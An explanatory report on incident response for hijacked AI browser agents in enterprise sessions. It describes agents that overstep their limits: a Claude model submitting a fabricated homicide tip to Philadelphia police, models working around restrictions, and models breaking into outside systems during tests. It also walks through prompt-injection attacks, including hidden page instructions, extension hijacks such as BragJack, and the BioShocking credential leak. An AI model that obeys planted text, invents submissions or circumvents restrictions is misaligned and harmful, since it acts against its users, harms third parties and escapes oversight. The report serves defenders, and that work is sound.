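# Incident response for hijacked AI agents in enterprise browser sessions

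## Browser agents, signed-in sessions and injected instructions

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's task. Companies run these agents in browsers where an employee is already signed in to mail, files and business applications, so the agent can update a customer record or book a meeting without its own account. An outsider can sometimes make the agent follow their instructions instead of the employee's by placing them in a web page, email or shared document that the agent reads. The agent then acts with whatever access the employee has.

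Incident response is the organised work of handling a security incident. Its usual stages are preparation, detection and analysis, containment (stopping further harm), eradication (removing the cause), recovery, and a review afterwards. These stages overlap because a security team often has to contain an incident before it understands it.

### The agent loop

A browser agent has two parts: a language model, and ordinary software that connects the model to a browser. Together they run a loop.

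1. The software captures the current page and passes it to the model.
2. The model receives the page along with the employee's request, the vendor's standing instructions and the steps so far. It outputs one next action, such as a click on the button labelled "Save".
3. The software performs that action in the browser.
4. The page changes, the software captures the result, and the loop starts again.

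When an employee asks for a meeting room on Thursday, the agent opens the booking page, reads the list of rooms, clicks a free slot, reads the confirmation and reports back. The agent keeps reading pages and acting on them until the model outputs a final answer or the employee stops it, and it can pause for approval.

The captured page may differ from what a person sees on the screen. *The Agentic Browser Landscape in 2026* (Manic, 2026) describes one Microsoft tool that gives the model an accessibility snapshot, a structured outline like those screen readers use, while Anthropic's computer-use tool works from screenshots. An outline or a text extract can include words too small or too pale for a person to notice. Text the model read on the third turn is normally still part of its input on the tenth, even if the agent has left the page.

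### Where the agent runs and whose cookies it uses

A cookie is a small value that a website stores in a browser and the browser sends back with later requests. An application uses a session cookie to recognize that a user has signed in. Each browser stores its own cookies, so the accounts the agent can access depend on which browser it controls.

| Form | Where the browser runs | Cookies it uses | Products in December 2026 |
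|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with a built-in agent | Employee's computer | The employee's existing ones | Copilot in Microsoft Edge for Business, Gemini auto browse in Chrome |
| Extension in an ordinary browser | Employee's computer | The employee's existing ones | ChatGPT's Chrome extension, Claude in Chrome |
| Desktop app with its own browser | Employee's computer, inside the vendor's app | A separate set, from new logins or an import | ChatGPT desktop app, Claude Desktop |
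| Remote browser | Vendor's cloud | A separate set, kept in the cloud | ChatGPT cloud browser |

Microsoft made browser control by its Copilot Cowork agent generally available in Edge for Business in November 2026, as 快科技 reported in *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026). Nopanen (2026), in *Copilot Cowork browser use*, tried it earlier and found that it was off until an administrator enabled it. It worked in a hidden Edge tab with the user's own sign-ins, and the user followed its progress through chat updates. A separate feature, Browse with Copilot, was still in limited preview in August. It is easier to notice because Microsoft puts a blue hue around the tab in use. For Chrome, Google Cloud lets administrators turn on auto browse by policy for eligible Google Workspace users, and designed it to pause before making a purchase or sending an email. Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon and Dia, which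 also have built-in agents, were all on the market when Manic surveyed the field in March 2026.

Extensions bring the same access to a browser the company already uses. Since October 2026 ChatGPT's extension has been able to send messages, fill in forms and download files in open Chrome tabs. It acts in Work mode and only reads in Chat mode, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026). The extension also runs in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, according to Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026), so standardising on another browser does not necessarily keep it out. OpenAI's documentation for using the extension with its coding agent, *Codex Chrome extension*, lists Gmail, Salesforce and internal tools as suitable sites, and the install prompt may include permission to read and change all data on all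 websites.

Some companies will have a browser agent enabled without having chosen it. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, the extension is on by default for Team plans. It is also on by default for Enterprise plans, unless the company has already disabled it or has enabled Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

ChatGPT's desktop app has its own browser, which mostly keeps the agent separate from the employee's everyday sessions. It does not use the employee's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, so the employee has to sign in again there. Claude's desktop app also has its own browser, but an employee can import cookies into it from an everyday browser, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. Every site on the import list starts out selected, including banking, email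 and sign-in providers, though an owner of the company's account can switch the import off. If the preferred browser is unavailable, Claude notifies the user and continues in the other one, so knowing that the agent was Claude isn't enough to tell which cookies were in use.

The cloud browser runs on a remote computer. The employee signs in through a form that passes the password to that computer, and the session remains available for future tasks until it expires or someone clears it. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, tasks can continue after the employee closes the laptop. Switching off the employee's machine therefore does not stop this kind of agent.

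Older guidance often refers to ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's standalone browser with a built-in agent, which launched in October 2025 and stopped working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs Atlas users to the desktop app and the Chrome extension, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) says the cloud browser also takes over some of its functions. A security team that once checked one OpenAI browser may now need to check all three. Microsoft has also retired the name "Copilot Mode" in Edge, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools*, so a plan that relies on product names needs regular checking.

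ChatGPT can also drive a browser through Computer Use, a feature that operates desktop programs from the screen. Digital Matters points out that the site rules administrators set for the browser do not apply to Computer Use.

### How one login becomes a session

Take an employee who opens the company's expenses application on a Monday morning.

1. The browser requests the page. It has no session cookie for the application, so the application redirects it to the identity provider, the company's central login service, which vouches for the user to many applications.
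2. The employee enters a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The identity provider stores a session cookie of its own in the browser and sends the browser back to the application with proof of the login, often a one-time code.
3. The application verifies the proof and stores its own session cookie. This starts the signed-in session, the period in which the application accepts requests from this browser without asking for a new login.
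4. The browser attaches the application's cookie to each later request, automatically.
5. Many applications also obtain two tokens, which are credentials that programs use when they call one another. An access token lets the expenses application read, say, the employee's calendar, and commonly lasts about an hour. A refresh token lasts much longer, and its only job is to obtain new access tokens.

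When the employee opens a second application, the browser returns to the identity provider. The identity provider checks its existing cookie and confirms the employee's identity to the application, usually without a password prompt. An agent in that browser can therefore often enter applications that the employee has not opened that day. An identity provider cookie imported into Claude's desktop browser could have the same effect, unless the company's login rules tie the session to the original browser or device.

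When the agent clicks "Submit" on an expense claim, the browser builds the request much as it would for a human click and attaches the session cookie. The application uses the cookie to identify the employee, checks the employee's permissions and records the claim under the employee's name. The cookie proves that the browser holds a valid session but carries no information about who wanted the click.

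Other clues may exist. A cloud browser connects from a different network address, and OpenAI warns that some websites block automated agents. At best, these clues show that a program did the clicking, which is also true when an agent is doing a legitimate task for an employee. Amazon and Perplexity are in court over the resemblance between agent and human browsing. Manic reports that Amazon alleges Comet disguises automated browsing as a person using Chrome, while Perplexity answers that the agent acts with the user's own credentials and permissions.

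Vendors have worked to keep passwords away from models. Microsoft says Copilot does not access saved passwords, and OpenAI hides from the model what the employee types into the cloud browser's sign-in form. These measures prevent the agent from leaking those passwords, but they do little to limit what it can do once the session exists. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that the cloud browser returns to a site with saved cookies and no stored password. One login may leave two cookies and two tokens, each with its own expiry, so a single logout may not end the agent's access.

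### What the same-origin policy leaves open

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to defend against hostile websites by stopping one website from reading another's data. An employee might have a recipe site open in one tab and webmail in another. If a script on the recipe page tries to fetch the inbox, the browser blocks it from reading the contents unless the mail service has explicitly opted to share them. Without this policy, any page could read every account open in the same browser.

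The rule constrains scripts on web pages. It does not apply to a person who reads a message in one tab and pastes it into another, or to an agent that reads and types in both tabs on that person's behalf. Moving information between sites is much of what makes agents useful. Google Cloud gives the example of an agent that reads a document and uses it to create a sales record in a customer database. This breaks no browser rule. Copying a private message into a public form wouldn't break one either, so the browser would have no basis for blocking it.

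### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that an agent reads in a web page or other content and wrongly treats as instructions. In a harmless example, a gardening page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "pineapple". An employee who asks for a summary of the page gets one that ends with "pineapple", probably without ever having seen the instruction.

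An attacker can use the same method to tell the agent to open the mail tab and forward a message, for instance. When it launched Atlas, OpenAI warned in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that such instructions might be in a webpage or an email and could lead to theft of data from signed-in sites or to actions the user never intended. The attacker does not need to control the website, since permission to post a comment, send a calendar invitation or edit a shared file may be enough.

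The weakness arises because, on each turn, the software joins the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's request, the earlier steps and the new page into one sequence, and the model computes its output from all of it. Markers label where each part came from, and vendors train their models to give the user's words priority over a page's. But that priority is a learned tendency that nothing inside the model enforces, so an unusual or cleverly worded page can cause the model to give the page's words priority instead.

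A programmer can send a command and a customer's name to a database separately, and the database will never run the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no equivalent barrier between the user's request and the text of a web page, because it interprets both in the same computation.

Agents need many of the instructions they find on web pages, so deleting them all would not solve the problem. A form may require dates in a certain order, or an employee may tell the agent to follow the steps in an onboarding document. Whether the agent should obey an instruction depends on what the employee wanted, which the instruction's wording often doesn't show.

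Vendors therefore add checks around the model. According to Anthropic, Claude's software asks for permission before the agent first acts on a site, blocks high-risk sites and compares each action with the user's request. The permission prompt is probably the weakest of these against injection, because an employee who wants help with email will approve the mail site, and the malicious text may then arrive by email. A confirmation before the agent sends something is better timed, but it relies on the employee reading it carefully. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards cannot remove the risk, and OpenAI has acknowledged much the same about Atlas. In mid-2026, researchers tricked six AI browsers into leaking user credentials, The Next Web reported.

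The vendors give different advice on how much to entrust to an agent under these conditions. Anthropic strongly advises against using its browser tools for actions involving financial accounts or other people's personal data. OpenAI tells users to review sensitive steps, but its suggested tasks for the cloud browser include reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software.

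## What counts as a hijacked agent

A hijack is the state in which an agent takes actions that injected instructions, and not its user, called for. A security team can check for it with three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Content from someone other than the user or the vendor reached the agent.
2. The agent acted on that content as an instruction.
3. The user had not asked for the resulting action.

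The content can also come from inside the company. A colleague who plants text in a shared spreadsheet can hijack the agent of the next person who opens it. The author doesn't have to mean harm. Suppose an onboarding document tells new staff to email a form to the personnel office, and an employee asks an agent to summarize the document. If the agent sends the email, all three conditions hold even though nobody attacked anyone. The security team still has to stop the agent and undo the action, and in the first hour it seldom knows what the author intended.

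The third condition takes the most judgement, because a short request covers many steps that the user never spells out. "Reconcile this invoice" plainly covers opening the accounting application and probably covers searching the mailbox for the purchase order, but it does not cover changing the mailbox's settings. Emailing the supplier about a discrepancy is a borderline case. A workable test is whether the user would have recognised the step as part of the job if told about it beforehand.

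An agent may still count as hijacked even if the employee clicked "Allow." If planted text led the agent to request permission, the click shows only that the employee saw a prompt and accepted it. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reviews earlier research that found that people do not reliably notice browser warnings and that frequent prompts reduce their attention.

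A normal-looking answer is weak evidence that nothing happened. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security consultancy Trail of Bits describes planting text that made an agent show a harmless summary in place of the real one. An employee who saw that summary would report in good faith that the agent had worked as usual.

### Stolen cookies, malicious extensions and dishonest employees

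Several other incidents leave similar entries in an application's log, because the application records the employee's name in each case.

A thief who copies a session cookie, for instance with malware on the employee's laptop, can load it into another browser and use the account. No content reached an agent, so the first condition isn't met, and switching the agent off doesn't stop the thief. The security team has to end the session and find out how the cookie left the browser, or the thief may soon steal the next one. If a hijacked agent hands over a password or key, the attacker can keep using it after the agent has stopped, so the team has to deal with both a hijack and a credential theft.

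Browser extensions are harder to classify. An extension can hijack an agent by taking command of it, but one that reads web pages by itself and sends them to its maker is not a hijack, because it needs no agent. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes BragJack, a technique that the security company Forever Security demonstrated on five products. The assistants in these products accept commands from one trusted web page on the vendor's site, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. The researchers' extension altered that page and sent its own commands through it. The extension needed permission to change web pages, which ad blockers also use, and permission to change the browser's network traffic.

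The extension could direct the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, but not Chrome's own assistant. It could read local files through both Comet and Chrome's assistant, and through the latter it could also turn on the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude are not in the public register of vulnerabilities and rest on Forever Security's own account. The article is inconsistent about whether the victim has to click anything.

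BragJack meets all three conditions, even though no web page misled the model. Trent (2026) explains in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that the extension gives the agent complete instructions, a method the researchers call "Prompt Forcing". Training a model to distrust text on web pages would probably do little against this, because the commands arrive by the same route as the vendor's own. The security team also has to respond differently, by removing the extension first, because an agent restarted in the same browser would come under the same control.

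LayerX, a browser-security company, found another way for one extension to take over Claude's. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could use it to take data from Gmail, GitHub or Google Drive and to send emails as the user. Anthropic's fix added checks to the extension's standard mode, but LayerX says an attacker can get past them by switching the extension to its privileged mode without notifying the user. A company that relies on a vendor's patch should therefore find out whether anyone has retested it.

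The third condition fails when a dishonest employee asks for what the agent did, for example by telling it to send the customer list to a private address. The company then needs to preserve the request, restrict the account and bring in its lawyers and personnel staff, ideally before the employee learns of the inquiry. The employee may later blame a hijack, so the team should look for the planted text before accepting that explanation. It should be equally slow to accuse an employee, because if the agent was hijacked, that person is the best witness to what the task was.

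### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent can also do something nobody wanted when there is no planted text at all. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models did this on real websites. Anthropic sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
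- submitting a sensitive form that the model should have left alone
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a page-fetching tool

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

In the best documented case, Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, with a form for tips from the public. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in the form as if it were a witness and submitted it. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although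 the page contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the model's instructions forbade purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but did not forbid submitting forms in general.

The first two conditions do not hold, even though the page invited people to come forward and the model did. The invitation was an ordinary one, addressed to people who knew something. The model went to the form because it had been assigned to perform tasks on the page, and it made up the contents itself. No change to the police's page would have fixed the fault.

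Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip before Anthropic's call because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The recipient of an agent's mistake may have no practical way to notice it, so discovery can depend entirely on the agent's operator reading the logs.

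This was a test that involved no employee's session, but the behaviour can also occur in ordinary use. Anthropic says most of the cases it reported are forms of "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. An employee's agent may do the same when it cannot open a locked folder. Unusual actions in the agent's log are therefore not enough to show that someone planted text, and a team that assumes someone did may spend days looking for an attacker who does not exist.

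After an overstep, the company should stop the agent, undo the action and tell whoever received it. It should then look for the same behaviour in other tasks with similar instructions, close the gap in those instructions and report the case to the vendor. The search may need to be wide. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four more serious cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic found three of them in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A company has far fewer records, but it can also miss cases if it doesn't first list every place where agents leave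 them.

The table sets the five situations side by side.

| Incident | Condition that fails | First priority | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack by planted text | None | Stop the agent and end the sessions it could use | Opening the same page with another agent |
| Hijack through an extension | None | Remove the extension | Restarting the agent in the same browser |
| Stolen session cookie | The first: no content reached an agent | End the session and find the leak | Switching off the agent and closing the case |
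| Dishonest employee | The third: the user asked for the action | Preserve the request and restrict the account | Treating the case as a technical fault |
| Unprompted overstep | The first and second: no outside instruction | Stop the agent and undo the action | Hunting for an attacker |

A team that cannot yet tell which of these it faces does best to treat the incident as a hijack. Stopping the agent and ending the sessions helps in nearly every row of the table. The main drawback is that, if a dishonest employee is responsible, these steps warn them.

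### How planted text reaches other accounts

The definition assumes that text on one page can steer an agent into accounts the page itself could never open. Trail of Bits explains how with a model of four trust zones, areas between which data should move only under control:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, where the vendor's language model usually runs
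- browsing origins, meaning the separate websites the user visits, each with its own private data
- the external network, which includes the attacker's pages and files

It then names four kinds of unwanted information flow. In the first, untrusted text enters the chat from the external network. In the second, private data enters the chat from a website where the user is signed in. In the third, information in the chat flows back into a website, for example to log in or to change the browsing history. In the fourth, information in the chat leaves in an external request. The first alone can plant a falsehood in the agent's answer. An attacker who combines it with the second and fourth can take data from one account and have it sent elsewhere.

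Trail of Bits carried out such attacks on several products. It does not name them because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. In the simplest attack, a text file and a PDF made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. In another, Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account. When the account's user asked the agent to summarize the page or the latest message, it collected contact names or parts of other messages and leaked them. Any site that shows content from strangers is open to the same attack, and Trail of Bits lists Slack and LinkedIn as examples.

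The paper found that the agent could leak data without filling in a form or sending an email. It could put a name into a web address and open it. This worked even with a nonexistent address under a well-known domain, because the lookup itself sent the name across the network. The agent could also leak data through Google searches. For responders, this means that a log showing only visits to reputable sites may still contain evidence of data theft.

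In the other finding, a page caused the agent to open a login link for the attacker's account. The employee, unaware of the switch, might then type confidential information into that account. Ending the employee's own sessions would not stop this leak, because the session belongs to the attacker's account.

The post shows that these routes existed in some products, but it gives no success rates and so offers little evidence of how common they are. The University of Washington study by Roesner and Kohlbrenner does name its products. In late January and early February 2026, the two researchers tested seven, using the latest stable versions on a Mac. They built small websites on two domains and asked each agent questions by hand to test whether it could read a frame (a page embedded in another page) from a different site. They also tested whether it would type into a box when the instruction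 came from the user, and when it came from the page.

| Product tested | Read a frame from another site | Typed text when the user asked | Followed an instruction on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo, Copilot in Edge, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

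The researchers demonstrated the full theft on Atlas. A user visits a hostile page, which embeds a page from another site, and asks the agent for a summary. Planted text directs the agent to include the embedded page's content and enter the result in a form, which then submits itself to the attacker. The same-origin policy would have stopped a script from doing this. A hostile frame could also steal content from the page around it. This is more worrying for a company because business sites often carry third-party frames, such as advertisements, whereas many sites with private data refuse to load inside other sites' pages.

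Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the technical preconditions for the same theft, since each could read across sites and type. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not find planted text that these agents would obey, but they did not try hard to write any. They tested a plain request to do what the page instructed, and they warn that a cleverer text might succeed. They conclude that in these products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

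OpenAI declined their report on the grounds that it lacked a complete injection attack. The objection has some force, because a user who tells the agent to follow the page makes the attacker's job easier. The Atlas result is therefore good evidence of what an agent could reach if it followed an attacker's instructions, but weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could get it to do so.

The study found other differences that affect the scope of an investigation. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read text in a password field that the screen showed only as dots. A hijacked agent may therefore have seen a password that an employee typed but had not yet submitted. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside a page, which none of the other products did. On their website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution against that extension in particular. In their paper, they recommend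 that users avoid agentic browsers altogether for now.

Part of the table is out of date. Atlas no longer exists, and Copilot's harmless result came before Microsoft gave it control of the browser in Edge. A company would need to test Copilot again before relying on that result.

### How often the attacks succeed

In June 2026, LayerX tested a technique called BioShocking on six agents, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). The LayerX researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent had accepted the game's rules, the next step was to open another page and copy what it found there. That page redirected to the victim's code repository at work, where the agent copied login credentials and passed them on.

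All six agents did so, and none flagged it as a violation of its rules. They were ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three products from smaller companies, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. LayerX had used a harmless text file in place of real credentials. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, according to LayerX, while Perplexity closed the report without acting and the three smaller companies did not reply. Anthropic attempted a fix that LayerX says failed. The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* says that most of the six still fall for it.

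LayerX's six-out-of-six result is not a useful success rate, because LayerX refined one attack until it worked and then showed that it worked widely. A success rate requires a fixed set of attacks and a count of how many succeeded. Anthropic measured one in August 2025, when it first tested its Chrome extension. *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* (Edwards, 2025) reports that attacks succeeded nearly a quarter of the time. Anthropic has since replaced the models it tested, so the figure shows where the products started but is too outdated for a 2026 risk assessment.

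A company that wants a current attack success rate should check the system card for the exact model its agent runs. The system card is the document in which a vendor publishes its safety tests. A rate measured with the vendor's filters switched on does not apply to a set-up without them, and a rate for one attempt per attack is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, so repetition is less effective than this calculation suggests. But an attacker who can study the failures and rewrite the text may do better.

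The rate also doesn't measure how often attackers try to hijack an agent. A company whose agents read thousands of incoming emails a day may be more exposed at a rate of 0.1% than a company whose agents read only its own internal pages would be at 5%.

All the attack studies above are demonstrations. The Washington researchers used their own accounts and no real person's sensitive data. LayerX used its text file. Trail of Bits found its flaws during security assessments, and The Hacker News states that BragJack has not appeared in real attacks. These studies show that a plan for a hijack is worth having, but not how many companies have needed one. The Philadelphia tip did reach a real police database, but the cause was an overstep.

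Demonstrations also tend to make incidents look tidier than they are, because the researcher knows which page held the text, what the agent did next and when it stopped. A security team starts an investigation without knowing any of this.

### A severity scale

The team has to act before it knows everything, so it needs to rank incidents by what has happened so far, and four levels are enough for this.

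| Level | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attempt blocked | Planted text reached the agent or a filter in front of it, and the agent kept to its task | The agent reports that a page contained instructions and ignores them |
| 2. Agent misled without effect | The agent followed the text but read no extra private data, changed nothing and sent nothing out | A summary ends with a word the page's author chose |
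| 3. Unauthorised action | The agent read, changed or sent something the user had not asked for, with no confirmed loss | The agent opens a payroll file during a travel booking |
| 4. Confirmed loss | Data reached an outsider, or money left the company | The agent sends the payroll file to an outside address |

A level 1 incident does not meet the second condition, so it is not a hijack. It is still worth recording, because other agents in the company may encounter the same text, and a filter that caught it once may miss it the next time.

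Reading is the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Opening a file counts as harm even if nothing seems to have changed, because the contents enter the chat context and normally go from there to the vendor's servers. An attacker could also use them through any planted instruction that the agent encounters later in the task. The law has its own tests for whether this is a breach.

Level 2 requires more proof than its name suggests. Trail of Bits showed that opening a web address can be enough to leak data, so if a misled agent visited any address the task did not require, the team should read the full address before settling on level 2. A false answer can also cause harm later if the employee acts on it. If planted text changes the bank details in a summary and the employee pays the wrong account, the incident belongs at level 4 because the company has lost money, even though the agent took no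 unauthorised action in any application.

In level 4, "confirmed" means that evidence shows the loss, such as a record of the outgoing request and its contents. A team with strong grounds for suspicion but no such evidence should label the incident level 3 with suspected loss and contain it as if it were level 4, because waiting for confirmation would give the attacker more time. The team should raise or lower the level as evidence comes in and record the time and reason for each change, since other people will later ask what the company knew and when.

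The scale measures an incident's effect, not its cause, so it also works for oversteps. The false police tip would be a level 3 because the model sent something Anthropic had not wanted, but nobody lost data or money. The levels also don't measure size. One leaked address and a million are both level 4, so the number of people or the sum of money has to appear next to the level.

### The invoice case

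The following case is invented. It puts the conditions and the scale to work on a single morning.

At 09:00 on a Tuesday, a finance employee at a company with offices in Germany and the United States asks a browser agent to reconcile a supplier's invoice with the company's records. The agent runs in the employee's own browser, which is signed in to mail, shared files and the accounting application. To check the invoice, the agent opens a page on the supplier's website, where someone has planted text that the employee never sees.

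| Time | What happens | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The employee asks the agent to reconcile the invoice | None |
| 09:04 | After reading the supplier's page, the agent searches the mailbox for customer lists | 3 |
| 09:06 | It opens a file with 1,200 customer records | 3 |
| 09:09 | It submits the contents of the file to a form on an outside website | 4 |
| 09:11 | It creates a rule that forwards incoming mail to an outside address | 4 |
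| 11:40 | The security team receives its first alert | 4 |

All three conditions hold. The text came from the supplier's page, the agent acted on it, and a request to reconcile an invoice does not cover a search for customer lists. If the agent had searched for the invoice number at 09:04 instead, the search would have been a normal part of the task. The two searches would look the same in a log that records only "mailbox searched".

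All four movements that Trail of Bits describes also occurred that morning. Text from the external network entered the chat, followed by private data from the mailbox and the file store. The agent then sent that data to an outside form. Finally, it used the chat's contents to change settings on a website where the employee was signed in, which created the forwarding rule.

The agent worked through the employee's own sessions, so none of this required a stolen password or a break-in. The supplier may also be a victim, since an attacker could have altered its page or posted the text in a section open to visitors.

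The agent's unwanted actions took seven minutes, and the alert came two hours and 29 minutes after the last of them. The customer records left at 09:09, so nothing the team does at 11:40 can prevent that loss. The forwarding rule, however, has passed on every new message since 09:11, and it will keep doing so after the agent has finished and the employee has closed the browser.

The levels in the table assume full knowledge of the incident. At 11:40, the security team has only one alert and an employee who remembers asking about an invoice. If the alert concerns the forwarding rule, the team has enough evidence to support level 3 immediately, with suspected loss of any mail that has arrived since the agent created the rule. The team has no reason yet to suspect that a customer file is involved.

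## What the plan must settle before an incident

When the alert arrives at 11:40 in the invoice case, the security team has to know which applications that browser could reach, who may switch the agent off, whether the records from 09:00 still exist and whom to call at the vendor. It can't work this out on the spot, so the company has to settle it in advance and rehearse the plan, because an untested plan usually contains a wrong phone number or a missing permission.

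### The published guidance

The broadest guide is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which is revision 3 of SP 800-61 from the US standards institute NIST. It replaces a 2012 handbook written when most incidents were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The guide leaves out detailed technical instructions, which change too often for a fixed document, and lists outcomes under six headings. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. For browser agents, the most useful parts concern who has authority to act and what suppliers must do.

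The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) applies those headings to AI systems. The coalition is an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open. The framework's main additions are containment measures for different kinds of AI system and sample playbooks. Each playbook is a step-by-step procedure for one type of incident, written in a format that software can run.

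OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, wrote its *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) for security staff with no background in AI. The guide includes sample response times, as well as team structures for companies of different sizes. In one example, which is close to the invoice case, researchers used hidden text on a web page to direct Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, to send data from a signed-in session to an outside site. Much of the guide's advice on repair is about retraining models and checking model files, which a company can't do if it gets its agent from a vendor.

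The newest of the four guides, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), comes from six cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May 2026. The guide is strongest on controls to build in before an agent starts work, such as a way to interrupt a task and human approval for high-impact actions. On response, it offers little beyond advice to develop and test procedures for a compromised agent. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would have ruled out letting an agent reconcile invoices in a browser signed in to the company's customer files.

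### A sample playbook that leaves the agent running

The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for prompt injection starts with a scan of user inputs, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack texts. If the scan finds nothing, the playbook ends, so an attack with new wording may never trigger the later steps. Otherwise, the next step depends on where the scan found the text.

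| Where the text was | What the playbook prescribes | Does the agent stop? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's input | Suspend the session and have a person review the prompts | Yes, for that session |
| Web content | Check the retrieved document more strictly, rank it lower or remove content from it | No |
| The agent's configuration | Take the agent offline and start a security review | Yes |

All three branches then alert the security team, log the incident and end.

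Filtering the document is a reasonable response if the software catches the text before the model reads it. That is a blocked attempt, level 1 on the severity scale. Once the model has read the text, filtering the document does not remove that text from the agent's input. The web branch also has no step for checking whether the agent has already acted.

The playbook's age may explain the gap. The file's listed creation date is 30 April 2024, when AI systems with web access typically looked up documents and answered questions from them. A poisoned document mostly leads to a bad answer there, but a browser agent that reads the same document can send email.

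The step missing from the prompt-injection playbook appears elsewhere in the framework. The general advice for containing an agent is to disable its tools, and the sample playbook for memory tampering isolates the agent's session. But a team that loads the prompt-injection playbook into its automation software as published will miss the step.

In the invoice case, the web branch would have filtered the supplier's page, alerted the team and made a log entry, but the forwarding rule would have kept sending the employee's mail to the attacker. Even the stricter branch for user input would not have been enough, because suspending a conversation with an agent does not sign the browser out of any accounts.

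A playbook for browser agents needs at least these steps when the text came from a web page, email or document:

1. Find out whether the model read the text before a filter caught it. If nobody can tell, assume that it did.
2. Stop the task, including any part running in the vendor's cloud, and tell the employee not to restart it.
3. Save the agent trace, the record of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, and ask the vendor to preserve its own copy.
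4. End the signed-in sessions that the agent could use.
5. Look for changes that keep working without the agent, such as forwarding rules and shared links.
6. Check whether other employees' agents read the same content.
7. Set the severity level and bring in whoever decides on notifications.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. That order suits a poisoned database, which will still be there in an hour, but it is risky while an agent is sending out files. It is better for one person to stop the agent while another saves the trace. The company should test beforehand whether stopping a task in the agent product it uses erases any of the record.

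### An inventory of agents and what they can reach

Nelson and colleagues recommend automatically updated inventories of software, suppliers' services and data, partly because these help to expose tools that staff use without approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to keep a similar registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent that isn't listed.

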